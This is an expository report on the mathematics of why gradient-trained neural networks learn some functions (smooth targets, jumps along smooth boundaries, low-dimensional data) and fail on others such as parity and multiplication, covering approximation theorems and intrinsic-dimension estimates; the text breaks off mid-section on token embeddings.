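# Why smooth, differentiable neural networks succeed on some problems and fail on others

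## What kind of function a neural network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Successive layers multiply the numbers, add them up and apply a simple nonlinear function, producing outputs such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. A forward pass is one run through the layers without writing down any intermediate output. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them gradually, using many examples, until the outputs are close to the right answers. The target function is the true rule from inputs to answers that the network is supposed to reproduce.

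Gradient-based training works very well on photographs, speech and language, but on some problems that a programmer would solve in a few lines of code, it does no better than guessing. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network on strings of random bits to report whether the number of ones at certain undisclosed positions was odd or even, a rule called parity. The network did worse as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits its accuracy was still no better than chance after a reasonable training time. Yet the network was large enough that, for every such rule, some setting of its weights gives the right answer on every string.

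A transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) can fail to learn multiplication even when it has enough layers to do it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and output the product directly. With standard training, the models got less than 1% of products right, and going from 2 layers to 12 did not help. The same two-layer design got all of them right when the training examples at first included the written working, which the researchers then removed piece by piece. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) changed only the spacing of the digits. Their small transformer scored 1% in a single run without spaces between the digits, and 78%, 80% and 89% in three runs with them. With the working written out, it reached 100%.

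The arithmetic was the same at 1% and at 89%, but the way the problem was posed changed how well it suited the kind of function a transformer computes and the procedure for finding its weights. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, argued in 2017 that continuous mappings cannot capture most programs. To understand that claim, it helps to know exactly what "continuous" means for a network.

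### A network small enough to draw

A common building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero if not: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its graph is flat up to zero and then climbs at 45 degrees. Three of these units make a network with one input x:

f(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + 3·ReLU(x − 6)

The first layer holds the three units, each with its own offset (0, −2 and −6). The second layer multiplies their outputs by 1, −2 and 3 and adds 1. The resulting curve, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use as an illustration, stays at 1 until x = 0, rises to 3 at x = 2, falls to −1 at x = 6 and then rises with slope 2. Each unit adds one bend, and its weight in the second layer is the change of slope at that bend. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the general recipe for building any one-input curve with finitely many straight pieces this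 way.

The curve has corners but no gaps, because each ReLU is continuous and so is any sum of continuous functions. The output also changes continuously with the weights, and training depends on this. If the bend at 2 moves to 2.01, no point on the curve shifts by more than 0.02. If the last weight goes from 3 to 3.1, the output at x = 8 rises by 0.2.

With two inputs, the function ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is zero on one side of the line x₁ = x₂ and rises at a constant slope on the other. The graph of a sum of such terms is like a sheet of paper with straight creases and no tears, and more layers make more creases. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that every ReLU network, however deep, is a continuous function made of flat pieces, because adding or composing such functions gives another of the same type.

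The network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) computes the distance between its two inputs. If the inputs are only zeros and ones, it returns 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A continuous function can compute this all-or-nothing logical rule exactly because the rule fixes the output at only four isolated points, and the function can vary continuously between them. Continuity alone is therefore a weak restriction on a network of this kind. How steep the function must be and whether training can find it matter more.

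### Continuous, differentiable, Lipschitz

A function is continuous if it has no jumps, meaning that the change in the output can be kept as small as one likes by making the change in the input small enough. The square root of x is continuous for x ≥ 0. A function is differentiable if it has a definite slope at every point, as x² does. ReLU is not differentiable at zero, because its slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right.

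A function is Lipschitz if its steepness has a ceiling, meaning that some number K satisfies

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ K·|u − v|

for every pair of inputs u and v. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant. ReLU has the constant 1. Neither of the other two examples has one at all: x² keeps getting steeper as x grows, and the square root is infinitely steep at zero (going from 0 to 0.0001 raises it by 0.01, a hundred times the change of input). So the function with the kink is the tamest of the three. In practice the kink does little harm. Software assigns it a slope, usually zero, and Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, describe the generalized gradient that puts this on a firm footing.

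Many transformers use rounded alternatives to ReLU, so they have no kinks. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that such a transformer is real-analytic in its weights and in the vectors that represent its input words, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. This is smoothness in a strict sense. For most of what follows, it is more useful to use the broad sense, in which a function is smooth if a small change in input produces only a small change in output.

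A network's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change for a given change in input. In a ReLU network, this constant is at most the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch the distance between two inputs, and ReLU never stretches distances. If two inputs are a distance d apart and the first two layers have spectral norms s₁ and s₂, the second layer's outputs are therefore at most s₁·s₂·d apart. Each later layer multiplies this bound by its own spectral norm.

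For the three-unit curve above, the first layer has the weights (1, 1, 1) and norm √3, and the second has (1, −2, 3) and norm √14. The product of the norms is about 6.5, but the steepest piece of the curve has slope 2. The bound is too high because it assumes that the first layer spreads a change over its units in exactly the proportions that the second layer amplifies most, which never happens here. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but notes that it can be far too high.

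The bound grows quickly with depth. A hundred layers that each stretch by at most 2 have a bound of about 10³⁰. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million weights while capping the norms. With a bound below 10, the model correctly predicted 21% of the next tokens (words or pieces of words) in internet text. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. A function that was actually that steep could change from one answer to another within a distance too small for any computer to resolve, so its continuity would make little practical difference. But the model seems to stay far from this worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

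Some common network components have no overall limit on steepness. Self-attention, which lets each position in a transformer draw on the others, has a finite Lipschitz constant within any bounded region of inputs, but Luo and colleagues point out that its bound grows with the size of the input and the length of the sequence. A large network is therefore usually continuous, but knowing this tells us little about how steep it is.

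### Why training needs gradual outputs

Gradient descent, the standard training method, uses a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and the method moves every weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose a network has one weight w and predicts w·x, and the only example is x = 2 with the answer 6. Starting at w = 1, the prediction is 2, the squared error is 16 and its slope with respect to w is −16. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 2.6 and the prediction to 5.2. One more step brings the prediction to 5.84. A real network has millions or billions of weights, so testing them one at a time would be impractical. A procedure called backpropagation computes all the slopes with roughly as much computation as a few forward passes.

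Gradient descent relies on the output changing when a weight changes slightly. If the prediction were instead a switch that returns 6 when w·x is above 5 and 0 otherwise, it would wrongly return 0 at both w = 1 and w = 1.01. The slope there would be zero, so the gradient would not show that a larger weight would help.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a case like this, with a target that passes through a staircase function of 55 steps. The staircase's slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so gradient descent cannot start. When they replaced each step with a steep S-shaped curve, training was slow and sometimes failed completely, depending on the starting point, because most of the approximate staircase is still nearly flat. An update rule that does not follow the gradient solved the same problem efficiently.

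Newhouse and colleagues explain that steepness in the inputs and steepness in the weights also go together. The weights of an early layer affect the output only through the later layers. If small changes in the input to those later layers change the output sharply, so do small changes in the early weights. A network can therefore be hard to train on a target that requires very steep layers, even when it can represent that target.

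### Where the jumps come from

A network that classifies photographs produces a score for each class, and a final step picks the highest. If "cat" has 0.501 and "dog" has 0.499, shifting 0.002 from cat to dog changes the answer. The answer therefore jumps from one class to another even though the scores change continuously. Training avoids this jump by computing the loss from the scores, usually after converting them to probabilities. The final step is applied only when the network is in use.

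Language models choose one token at each step, and each chosen token becomes part of the next input. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, which round the same value differently, and always took the highest-scoring token. Depending on the model and the test, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text. For one small model, they measured the gap between the top two scores. The median gap was about 0.00001 where the outputs diverged and about 5.9 in prompts whose outputs agreed. A single changed token was often enough to change the rest of the text, and for another model, 19% of grade-school math problems went from right to wrong or the reverse. A language model's text is therefore a discontinuous function of the scores it computes, even when the underlying network is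 perfectly smooth.

Some networks also contain jumps. In a mixture-of-experts model, a design common among large language models, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each input only to the few with the highest scores. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the output can jump wherever the last expert chosen ties with the first one left out. Such ties take up no volume in the space of inputs, but an input drifting at random eventually hits one. *ReMoE* (2024) explains why ReLU does not cause jumps even though it also switches units off. ReLU switches a unit off only once its contribution has reached zero, whereas an expert can be dropped while it still contributes a good deal. Mixture-of-experts models still train well, so occasional jumps evidently do not prevent good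 training.

### Fitting the data is not enough

Suppose the training examples are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x fits them, and so does y = x + sin(πx), which wiggles between them. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one function rather than the other. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond agreement with the examples. Mitchell proved that a learner without such a bias does no better than memorizing. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) distinguishes hard restrictions, which exclude some functions, from soft ones, which allow every function but favor some. A large ReLU network can approximate the wiggly curve as closely as one likes, so if it learns the line, its bias is soft.

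A network can go wrong in three ways, and the remedies differ.

A representation failure means that no network of practical size computes the target accurately enough. For example, the three-unit network above has only three bends, so it cannot follow a curve with twenty. Continuity can also cause this failure. According to *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), a transformer whose position codes stay within fixed bounds cannot correctly predict some very simple sequences if the right next token must score above every other token by a clear margin.

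In a training failure, good weights exist, but gradient descent does not find them in reasonable time. A combination lock presents a similar difficulty because it has a correct setting, but every wrong setting feels the same.

In a generalization failure, the network fits its training data but is wrong on new inputs. The wiggly curve, for example, matches all three training examples exactly but is off by a full unit at x = 0.5.

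*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey, divides a network's error in the same way. Approximation error is the error that the best available network would still make. Optimization error is the gap between the loss that training reached on the examples and the lowest loss possible on them. Statistical error comes from using a finite sample instead of all possible inputs.

A network may do badly on its own training data because no setting of its weights computes the function, or because training doesn't find one that does. The loss curve alone can't distinguish the two. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist for parity. For multiplication, Bai and colleagues already had a network of the same design that worked. Under standard training, their model learned the digits at both ends of the product but stalled on the middle ones, which depend on the most digit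 pairs and carries. When they added a second objective, predicting the running sum at each digit, the model learned the middle digits too.

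## Approximating smooth functions and jumps

The three-unit network above cannot follow a curve with twenty bends, but a larger network can. The universal approximation theorem extends this to every continuous function of any number of inputs. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved it for networks with one hidden layer, meaning a single layer of units between the inputs and the output. Each unit applies the same S-shaped function σ, which approaches 0 on the far left and 1 on the far right. The output is a weighted sum of N units:

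G(x) = α₁·σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_N·σ(y_N·x + θ_N)

Here x is the list of inputs, each between 0 and 1, and every α, y and θ is a weight. For any continuous target function f and any error ε above zero, there are an N and weights that put G(x) within ε of f(x) for every such x. In 1991 Kurt Hornik proved the same for any continuous, bounded σ that is not constant. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues proved it for any continuous σ that is not a polynomial, which covers ReLU.

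With one input, a network can approximate a curve by joining points on it with straight lines. Each bend takes one ReLU, and more points bring the lines closer to the curve. For many inputs, Cybenko argued by contradiction. Suppose the weighted sums of units could not get close to some continuous function. By a standard theorem, parts of the input region could then be given positive and negative weights, not zero everywhere, so that the weighted total of every possible unit's output is zero. Making a unit steeper turns it into a switch that is on at one side of a flat boundary and off at the other, so the part of the region on either side of any flat boundary would have a total weight of zero. Only a weighting that is zero everywhere has that property, which is a contradiction.

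The argument does not show how to construct a network or how many units it would need. Cybenko pointed this out, and suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". The theorem also gives no method for finding the weights, and it applies only to inputs inside the stated region.

### How the size grows with the number of inputs

Suppose that the target has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and a slope of at most 1. One crude way to approximate it is to cut the region into cubes of side h and use a constant value in each. The error is then about h, so an error of ε takes cubes of side ε, and there are (1/ε)^d of them. If the target has s derivatives of moderate size, a polynomial in each cube does better than a constant. A Taylor polynomial, which matches the function's value and derivatives at one point, leaves an error of about h^s. The cubes can then be larger, and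 their number falls to about

(1/ε)^(d/s)

Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, gives this as the established size for a network with one hidden layer and a smooth σ. For an error of 0.1 it comes to:

| Inputs | 1 derivative | 2 derivatives | 5 derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | about 3 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 100,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 10⁵⁰ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |

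The formula leaves out a constant factor, which can itself be large. With ten inputs and five derivatives, for example, the polynomial in each cube has 1,001 coefficients, so a real network would need far more than 100 weights. What the table does show is the growth from row to row. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, so networks could not classify photographs if the target had no structure beyond a few derivatives. (The next section takes up the structure that rescues them.)

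A cleverer design helps only somewhat. Yarotsky shows that any scheme in which the weights change continuously with the target needs at least about (1/ε)^(d/s) weights. Schemes without this requirement can use fewer. *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov--Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) describes a later theorem on very deep networks, whose depth grows in proportion to their size. For a target with one derivative, they need only about (1/ε)^(d/2) weights, which is 100,000 instead of 10¹⁰ for ten inputs. Yarotsky also shows that any single design that must serve all such targets needs at least about this many weights, so depth can at most halve the exponent here. In these very deep networks, two nearly identical targets can require very different weights, which probably makes training in small steps harder.

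### What depth adds

Depth helps much more with some particular functions, and Yarotsky's treatment of x² shows how. The building block is a "tooth" that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) + 2·ReLU(x − 1)

Feeding the output of g into another copy of g gives two teeth, because the first copy passes through the whole range from 0 to 1 twice. A third copy gives four teeth, and s copies give 2^(s−1). Writing g_s for the result of s copies, the approximation to x² is

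x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m

Each new term halves the spacing of the bends and divides the largest error by four. That error is 1/16 with one term (m = 1) and less than 1/4,000,000 with ten (m = 10). With ten terms, the network uses 30 ReLUs to build the sawtooth functions. A network with one hidden layer would need 1,023 units to draw the same curve, one for each bend.

Multiplication can be built from squaring, since xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), and polynomials can be built from multiplication. Yarotsky divides the input space into small cubes, puts a Taylor polynomial in each, and blends neighboring ones together. The ReLU network approximates any target with d inputs and s derivatives to within an error of ε, using about (1/ε)^(d/s)·ln(1/ε) weights and a depth of about ln(1/ε). So ReLU networks, despite their corners, approximate smooth functions almost as efficiently as networks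 with smooth units, though the number of weights still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The x² network also shows why the stated region matters. Outside the interval from 0 to 1, every tooth is zero, so the network returns x. At x = 3, it returns 3 instead of 9.

### Barron's exception

For some targets, the number of inputs drops out of the exponent altogether. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, described the target as a sum of waves of different frequencies, which is its Fourier representation. Multiplying the strength of each wave by its frequency and adding up the results gives a constant:

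C = ∫ |ω|·|f̂(ω)| dω

where ω is the frequency and f̂(ω) the strength. If C is finite, some network with one hidden layer of n units has a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/n on a ball of radius r. Doubling the units halves this bound, whether there are two inputs or two thousand.

The proof relies on the fact that, when C is finite, the target can be written as an average over infinitely many units. A random sample of n units approximates this average with a squared error that falls as 1/n. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country.

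The advantage comes from fitting the units to the target. Barron compared fitted units with a weighted sum of n functions chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of waves or polynomials. In the worst case, the squared error of such a sum cannot fall faster than n^(−2/d), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the error at that rate takes 32 times as many functions, compared with twice as many units in Barron's bound.

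However, C can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, d. For a bell-shaped bump, e^(−|x|²/2), C is at most √d, so the bound on a ball of radius 1 is 4d/n, which grows only linearly with d. If the target depends on only one weighted sum of the inputs, C does not depend on d. The bump is an exception among functions of the distance from a central point, for which C typically grows exponentially. If the target has about d/2 derivatives, C is guaranteed to be finite but can still be large.

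A jump makes C infinite because the waves that make it up weaken only in proportion to 1/frequency, so their strength multiplied by frequency never falls toward zero. When the inputs are bits, however, C is finite, because a smooth function can pass through the isolated points where the target is defined. For each bit of the sum of two d-bit integers, Barron derives a C of at most 2πd(d + 1) from earlier work on logical functions. A network of moderate size can therefore represent binary addition, even though each output bit is either 0 or 1. But Barron knew of no algorithm proven to find such networks for the whole class of targets in time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

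### A jump made from two units

The simplest jump is a target that equals 0 for x below zero and 1 for x above zero, with x between −1/2 and 1/2. Two ReLUs give a ramp of width w centered on the jump:

r(x) = (1/w)·ReLU(x + w/2) − (1/w)·ReLU(x − w/2)

To the left of −w/2, both units are off and r is 0. Between −w/2 and w/2, only the first unit is on, and r rises with slope 1/w. To the right of w/2, both units are on, their slopes cancel, and r stays at 1.

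The ramp is therefore exact outside a strip of width w. Inside the strip, the error is 1/2 next to the jump and shrinks to zero at either edge. The graph of the error consists of two triangles, each with base w/2 and height 1/2, so the total area is w/4. Because the whole interval has length 1, this is also the average error. A ramp of width 0.1 has an average error of 0.025 and a slope of 10. At a width of 0.001, the average error is 0.00025 and the slope is 1,000.

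The worst error remains 1/2 however narrow the ramp is. No continuous function can do better, because it takes nearly the same value just left and just right of the jump, while the target goes from 0 to 1. A value of 1/2 is off by 1/2 on both sides, and any other value is off by more on one side.

Whether a network can represent a jump thus depends on how error is measured. Cybenko showed that a network can match any rule that sorts inputs into finitely many classes, except on a set of inputs with arbitrarily small volume. If no input comes within w/2 of the boundary, the ramp makes no mistakes. The ramp's mean squared error is w/12, so its root-mean-square error falls more slowly than its average error as the ramp narrows. Cutting the root-mean-square error by a factor of ten requires a ramp a hundred times narrower.

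In a single layer, a slope of 1/w requires large weights. Several layers can build up the same slope from small ones. The function

h(t) = ReLU(2t − 1/2) − ReLU(2t − 3/2)

leaves the value 1/2 where it is and doubles the slope there. Ten copies of h after a gentle ramp make it 1,024 times steeper, and no weight in them exceeds 2.

The steepness still affects training, because sliding a narrow ramp slightly sideways changes the output only for the examples on the ramp. With 1,000 examples spread evenly over an interval of length 1 and a ramp of width 0.001, that is about one example. The other 999 contribute nothing to the gradient for the ramp's position.

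### Boundaries with a shape

With several inputs, a jump happens along a whole boundary. A flat boundary needs only the ramp used for a single jump, with a weighted sum of the inputs in place of x. A curved boundary needs a larger network, and Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017) determined how much larger in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*. One of their examples is a network that predicts whether a material will break under given forces. The answer switches abruptly from "intact" to "broken", but the force at which the material breaks may vary smoothly with the other conditions.

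Suppose the jump happens where x₁ equals b(x₂, …, x_d), for some smooth function b. The network can approximate b, subtract the result from x₁, and pass the difference through a ramp. The ramp uses two units, and the remaining units approximate b, which has one fewer input than the target.

As with the ramp, the mean squared error is roughly the width of the strip where the network is wrong. A root-mean-square error of ε therefore requires the boundary to be right to within about ε². If b has s derivatives, the earlier formula, with ε² for ε and d − 1 for d, gives a size of about

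(1/ε)^(2(d−1)/s)

Petersen and Voigtlaender proved that this many weights are enough for any target made of smooth pieces with smooth boundaries between them, if the pieces and boundaries both have s derivatives. The necessary depth depends on d and s but not on ε. They also proved that fewer weights are not enough in general if the number of bits needed to store each weight grows no faster than log(1/ε).

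For a target without jumps, the corresponding size is (1/ε)^(d/s). With two inputs, the exponent is the same with or without jumps, so a jump along a smooth curve does not change how fast the size grows as ε shrinks. With ten inputs, two derivatives and an error of 0.1, a jump raises the size from about 10⁵ to 10⁹. The jump always less than doubles the exponent. High-dimensional jumps require large networks mainly because the boundary is itself a high-dimensional function.

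### Learning jumps from noisy data

Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively*, asked how many examples such targets require. In their setting, the answers contain random noise, the smooth pieces have β derivatives and the boundaries have α. For a deep ReLU network that fits n examples as well as possible, the mean squared error falls, up to logarithmic factors, at the slower of two rates:

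n^(−2β/(2β+d)) for the smooth pieces, and n^(−α/(α+d−1)) for the boundaries

No method can beat this combined rate in the worst case. With two inputs and α = β = 2, both rates are n^(−2/3), so the jumps again leave the rate unchanged. With ten inputs and the same α and β, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data for a smooth target and about 45 times as much for one with jumps.

Many older methods do worse. In kernel regression, for instance, the prediction at a point is a weighted average of the answers at nearby examples. Imaizumi and Fukumizu define a linear estimator as any method whose prediction is

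Ψ₁(x)·Y₁ + … + Ψ_n(x)·Y_n

where Y₁ to Y_n are the observed answers and the factors Ψ depend only on where the examples lie. Fourier series, splines and Gaussian processes all fit this description. They match deep networks on smooth targets, but they cannot reach the best rate on targets with jumps. Near a jump, a kernel method blends answers from both sides, because its averaging weights are the same whether a jump is there or not. A neural network can move its bends to wherever the answers change.

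Imaizumi and Fukumizu tested this on a target function with two inputs and a jump along a straight line. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, larger than the jump at any point on the line. A network with three hidden layers of three units each had a lower average error than the kernel and Fourier methods at every sample size from 100 to 1,500.

This is good evidence that jumps do not put networks at a disadvantage, but it does not show that networks are better than other methods in general. The theorem compares networks only with linear estimators, and Imaizumi and Fukumizu say that other methods may also handle jumps well. It also assumes that training finds the best possible fit, and any shortfall adds to the error. Even for their tiny network, they used 100 random starting points to reduce the risk of a bad fit.

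### Waves that make a clean step

When a Fourier series approximates a function with a jump, the sum of waves overshoots near the jump by about 9% of the jump's height and then ripples. Adding more waves confines the ripples to a narrower strip but does not reduce the overshoot. This is the Gibbs phenomenon, and researchers have seen similar oscillations in neural networks trained on sharp transitions.

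The oscillations come from adding waves together. Davis, Motamed and Runborg (2026), in *Fourier Residual Networks Achieve Spectral Accuracy for Discontinuous Functions*, avoid them in the case of a step by feeding waves into one another. Their target is −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x. The first layer is a gentle wave, and each later layer adds a correction to the output of the one before:

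f₁(x) = sin(πx/2)

f_k(x) = f_(k−1)(x) + (1/π)·sin(π·f_(k−1)(x))

The correction pushes positive values toward 1 and negative values toward −1. Starting at x = 0.1, the first five layers give 0.16, 0.31, 0.57, 0.88 and 0.997. The curve always rises and never overshoots. Its average error falls at least as fast as 2^(−k), while the error of a Fourier series falls much more slowly.

For a target with one jump and smooth pieces on either side, Davis and colleagues prove that the error is at most a constant times

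2^(−L/2) + W^(−m+1/2)

where L measures the depth, W the width and m the number of derivatives of the pieces. The layers sharpen the jump, and the width takes care of the smooth parts. In this general case some oscillation can remain, but the strip it occupies shrinks rapidly with depth.

The weights in this construction stay bounded as the accuracy improves. Davis and colleagues contrast this with the two-ReLU ramp, whose weights grow as 1/w. The contrast applies only to a single-layer ramp, since repeated copies of h also avoid large weights. The slope still becomes large in both cases. It doubles with every layer of the wave network and is about 100,000 at the center of a 17-layer version.

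The theorem covers only functions of one input, and Davis and colleagues leave higher dimensions open. Their experiments used an algorithm that draws the frequencies at random and adds one layer at a time, instead of gradient descent, which tends to fit slow variation first (spectral bias). On the plain step, the algorithm reached a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁵ on the training examples by the 17th layer. On a target whose value and slope both jump, the error fell more slowly than the theorem allows for, even with 40 layers.

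### Which jumps are cheap

A small network can approximate a jump if the jump's boundary is smooth and depends on few inputs, and if slight blurring at the boundary is acceptable. The network must be large when the boundary is an irregular function of many inputs. No continuous network can keep the error small at every point right up to the boundary.

The number of jumps in a function is a poor guide to how many units a network needs to compute it. For example, a function that is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones changes 1,023 times between 0 and 1,023, so a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs needs more than a thousand units to compute it at every whole number in that range. A deep network can do it with 30, by dividing the number by 1,024 and applying Yarotsky's tooth ten times. For numbers below 8, dividing by 8 and applying the tooth three times is enough. The tooth takes 3/8 to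 3/4, then 1/2, then 1, and it takes 6/8 to 1/2, then 1, then 0. A thousand jumps in no particular pattern would not allow such a shortcut.

Discontinuity alone therefore cannot explain the failures described at the start of this report. Networks are good at sorting photographs into cats and dogs, a task that involves jumps. Yet gradient descent failed to learn parity on strings of bits, whose inputs are isolated points, so a smooth function can fit them all without a jump.

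## Why low-dimensional and layered structure helps

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. With two derivatives and an error of 0.1, the formula (1/ε)^(d/s) gives about 10^75,264 weights, yet networks with a few tens of millions of weights classify such photographs well. The photographs may vary in far fewer than 150,528 directions, and the rule that classifies them may also break up into steps that each use only a few numbers.

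### Data that fill few dimensions

Suppose a camera on a fixed stand photographs a lamp while someone turns the dimmer. Each photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, but the position of the dimmer determines them all, so the photographs lie along a curve. If the lamp can also swivel, they lie on a curved surface. Such curves and surfaces are manifolds, sets that look like flat space of some dimension when magnified enough. The manifold hypothesis is that real data lie on or near a manifold whose dimension, called the intrinsic dimension, is far below the number of recorded inputs.

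Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this dimension from the distances between neighboring images. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of data points within it. On a surface it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2^d. In many dimensions, most of a point's neighbors are therefore at nearly the same distance. If T_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbor, the estimate at one point is

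1 / (average of ln(T_k/T_j) for j = 1, …, k − 1)

Three neighbors at distances 2, 5 and 10 give an estimate of 0.9, while distances of 8, 9 and 10 give 6.1. Pope and colleagues combined the estimates from many points by averaging their inverses.

Other methods give different estimates of intrinsic dimension. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019) applied three estimators to two of the same datasets. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. Close to a real image, the model's corrections point back toward the manifold, so the number of independent corrections equals the number of directions that lead off it. The number of remaining directions is the intrinsic dimension.

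| Dataset | Pixels | Pope and colleagues | Nakada and Imaizumi | Kiani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 | 13–37 | 66–120 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1,024 | 13–26 | 9–28 | – |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,176 | 26–43 | – | – |

All these values are far below the number of pixels, but for MNIST they differ by more than a factor of ten. The low ones are probably too low. Pope and colleagues tested their estimator on images from a generator that turns 128 random numbers into an image. When they let only ten of the numbers vary, the images could have at most ten dimensions, and for one breed of dog the estimates settled near ten. When all 128 varied, the estimates from 10,000 images were only 20 to 32, about the same as when 64 varied. They also added noise with 256 independent directions to CIFAR-10, which raised its true dimension to at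 least 256, but the estimates were only 20 to 28. The estimate of 26 to 43 for ImageNet is therefore better read as a lower bound.

### What a low dimension buys

Pope and colleagues also used the generator in a controlled experiment, training a standard image classifier to tell generated basenjis from generated beagles. When they kept the picture size fixed and let more of the generator's numbers vary, from 16 up to 128, the classifier needed more training pictures to reach the same test error. When they instead kept all 128 varying and resized the pictures, from 16 by 16 pixels to 256 by 256, the number of training pictures needed hardly changed. Enlarging the pictures only repeated pixels, which gave the classifier more inputs but added no variation.

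Results on real data were similar but less consistent. For pairs of classes from four datasets, the number of examples needed mostly rose with the estimated dimension, though there were exceptions when training sets were small. In a cleaner test on pictures of letters, adding shifts, rotations and other transformations raised the estimated dimension from about 3 to about 9, and the classifier then generally needed more examples.

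Nakada and Imaizumi proved a theorem that fits these results. They cut the input space into small cubes of side h and count the cubes that contain data. If the count grows as (1/h)^d, then d is the data's Minkowski dimension. The definition does not require smoothness. The Koch curve, a snowflake outline with corners at every scale, has a dimension of 1.26. Their network puts a Taylor polynomial in each occupied cube and ignores the empty ones. For a target with β derivatives, its size and its mean squared error after n examples are about

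(1/ε)^(d/β) weights and n^(−2β/(2β+d)) error

These are the formulas for ordinary smooth targets, with the intrinsic dimension in place of the number of inputs. With two derivatives, halving the error takes about 180 times as much data if the dimension is 26, and would take 2^37,633 times as much if it were 150,528.

The theorem describes how fast the resources needed grow as the error shrinks, but the total can still be huge. In Nakada and Imaizumi's bound, the constant in front of the rate contains the factor D^d, where D is the number of inputs and d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. For MNIST, with 784 inputs and an intrinsic dimension of 13, that factor alone is above 10³⁷. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network. Some older methods, including kernel methods, also adapt to a low dimension if the data lie on a smooth manifold, so low dimension alone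 cannot explain why networks outperform them.

Kiani and colleagues showed that functions can be hard to learn even when the data lie on a one-dimensional curve. All strings of three bits can be listed so that each differs from the last in a single bit: 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. The same works for n bits, and a gently bending curve can follow such a list past exponentially many corners of an n-dimensional cube. They proved that when the data lie on this curve, methods that learn from averages over the examples, such as gradient descent, need exponentially many queries to learn certain small networks that compute parity. In their experiments, training on the curve succeeded only when n was small.

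The difficulty comes from the curve's length. If a moderate number of examples is enough for almost every point of the manifold to be near one, then copying the answer of the nearest example already works well for any target that a shallow network with moderate weights can compute. Kiani and colleagues suspect that real images fall between the two cases, partly because their dimension varies. In MNIST, it was 66 for images of the digit 1 and 120 for images of the digit 2.

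### Language does not lie on one smooth surface

Text looks like a harder case, since "cat" can't change gradually into "car". A language model replaces each token with a learned list of numbers called an embedding, and similar tokens often get similar embeddings. One can test whether these points lie on a manifold.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, drew a growing ball around each token and counted the tokens inside. On a manifold, the logarithm of the count rises linearly with the logarithm of the radius, as long as the radius is small compared with the manifold's bends, and the slope is the dimension. A significant change in slope is evidence against a smooth manifold, and an increase is also evidence against a fiber bundle, which is roughly a manifold thickened in extra directions.

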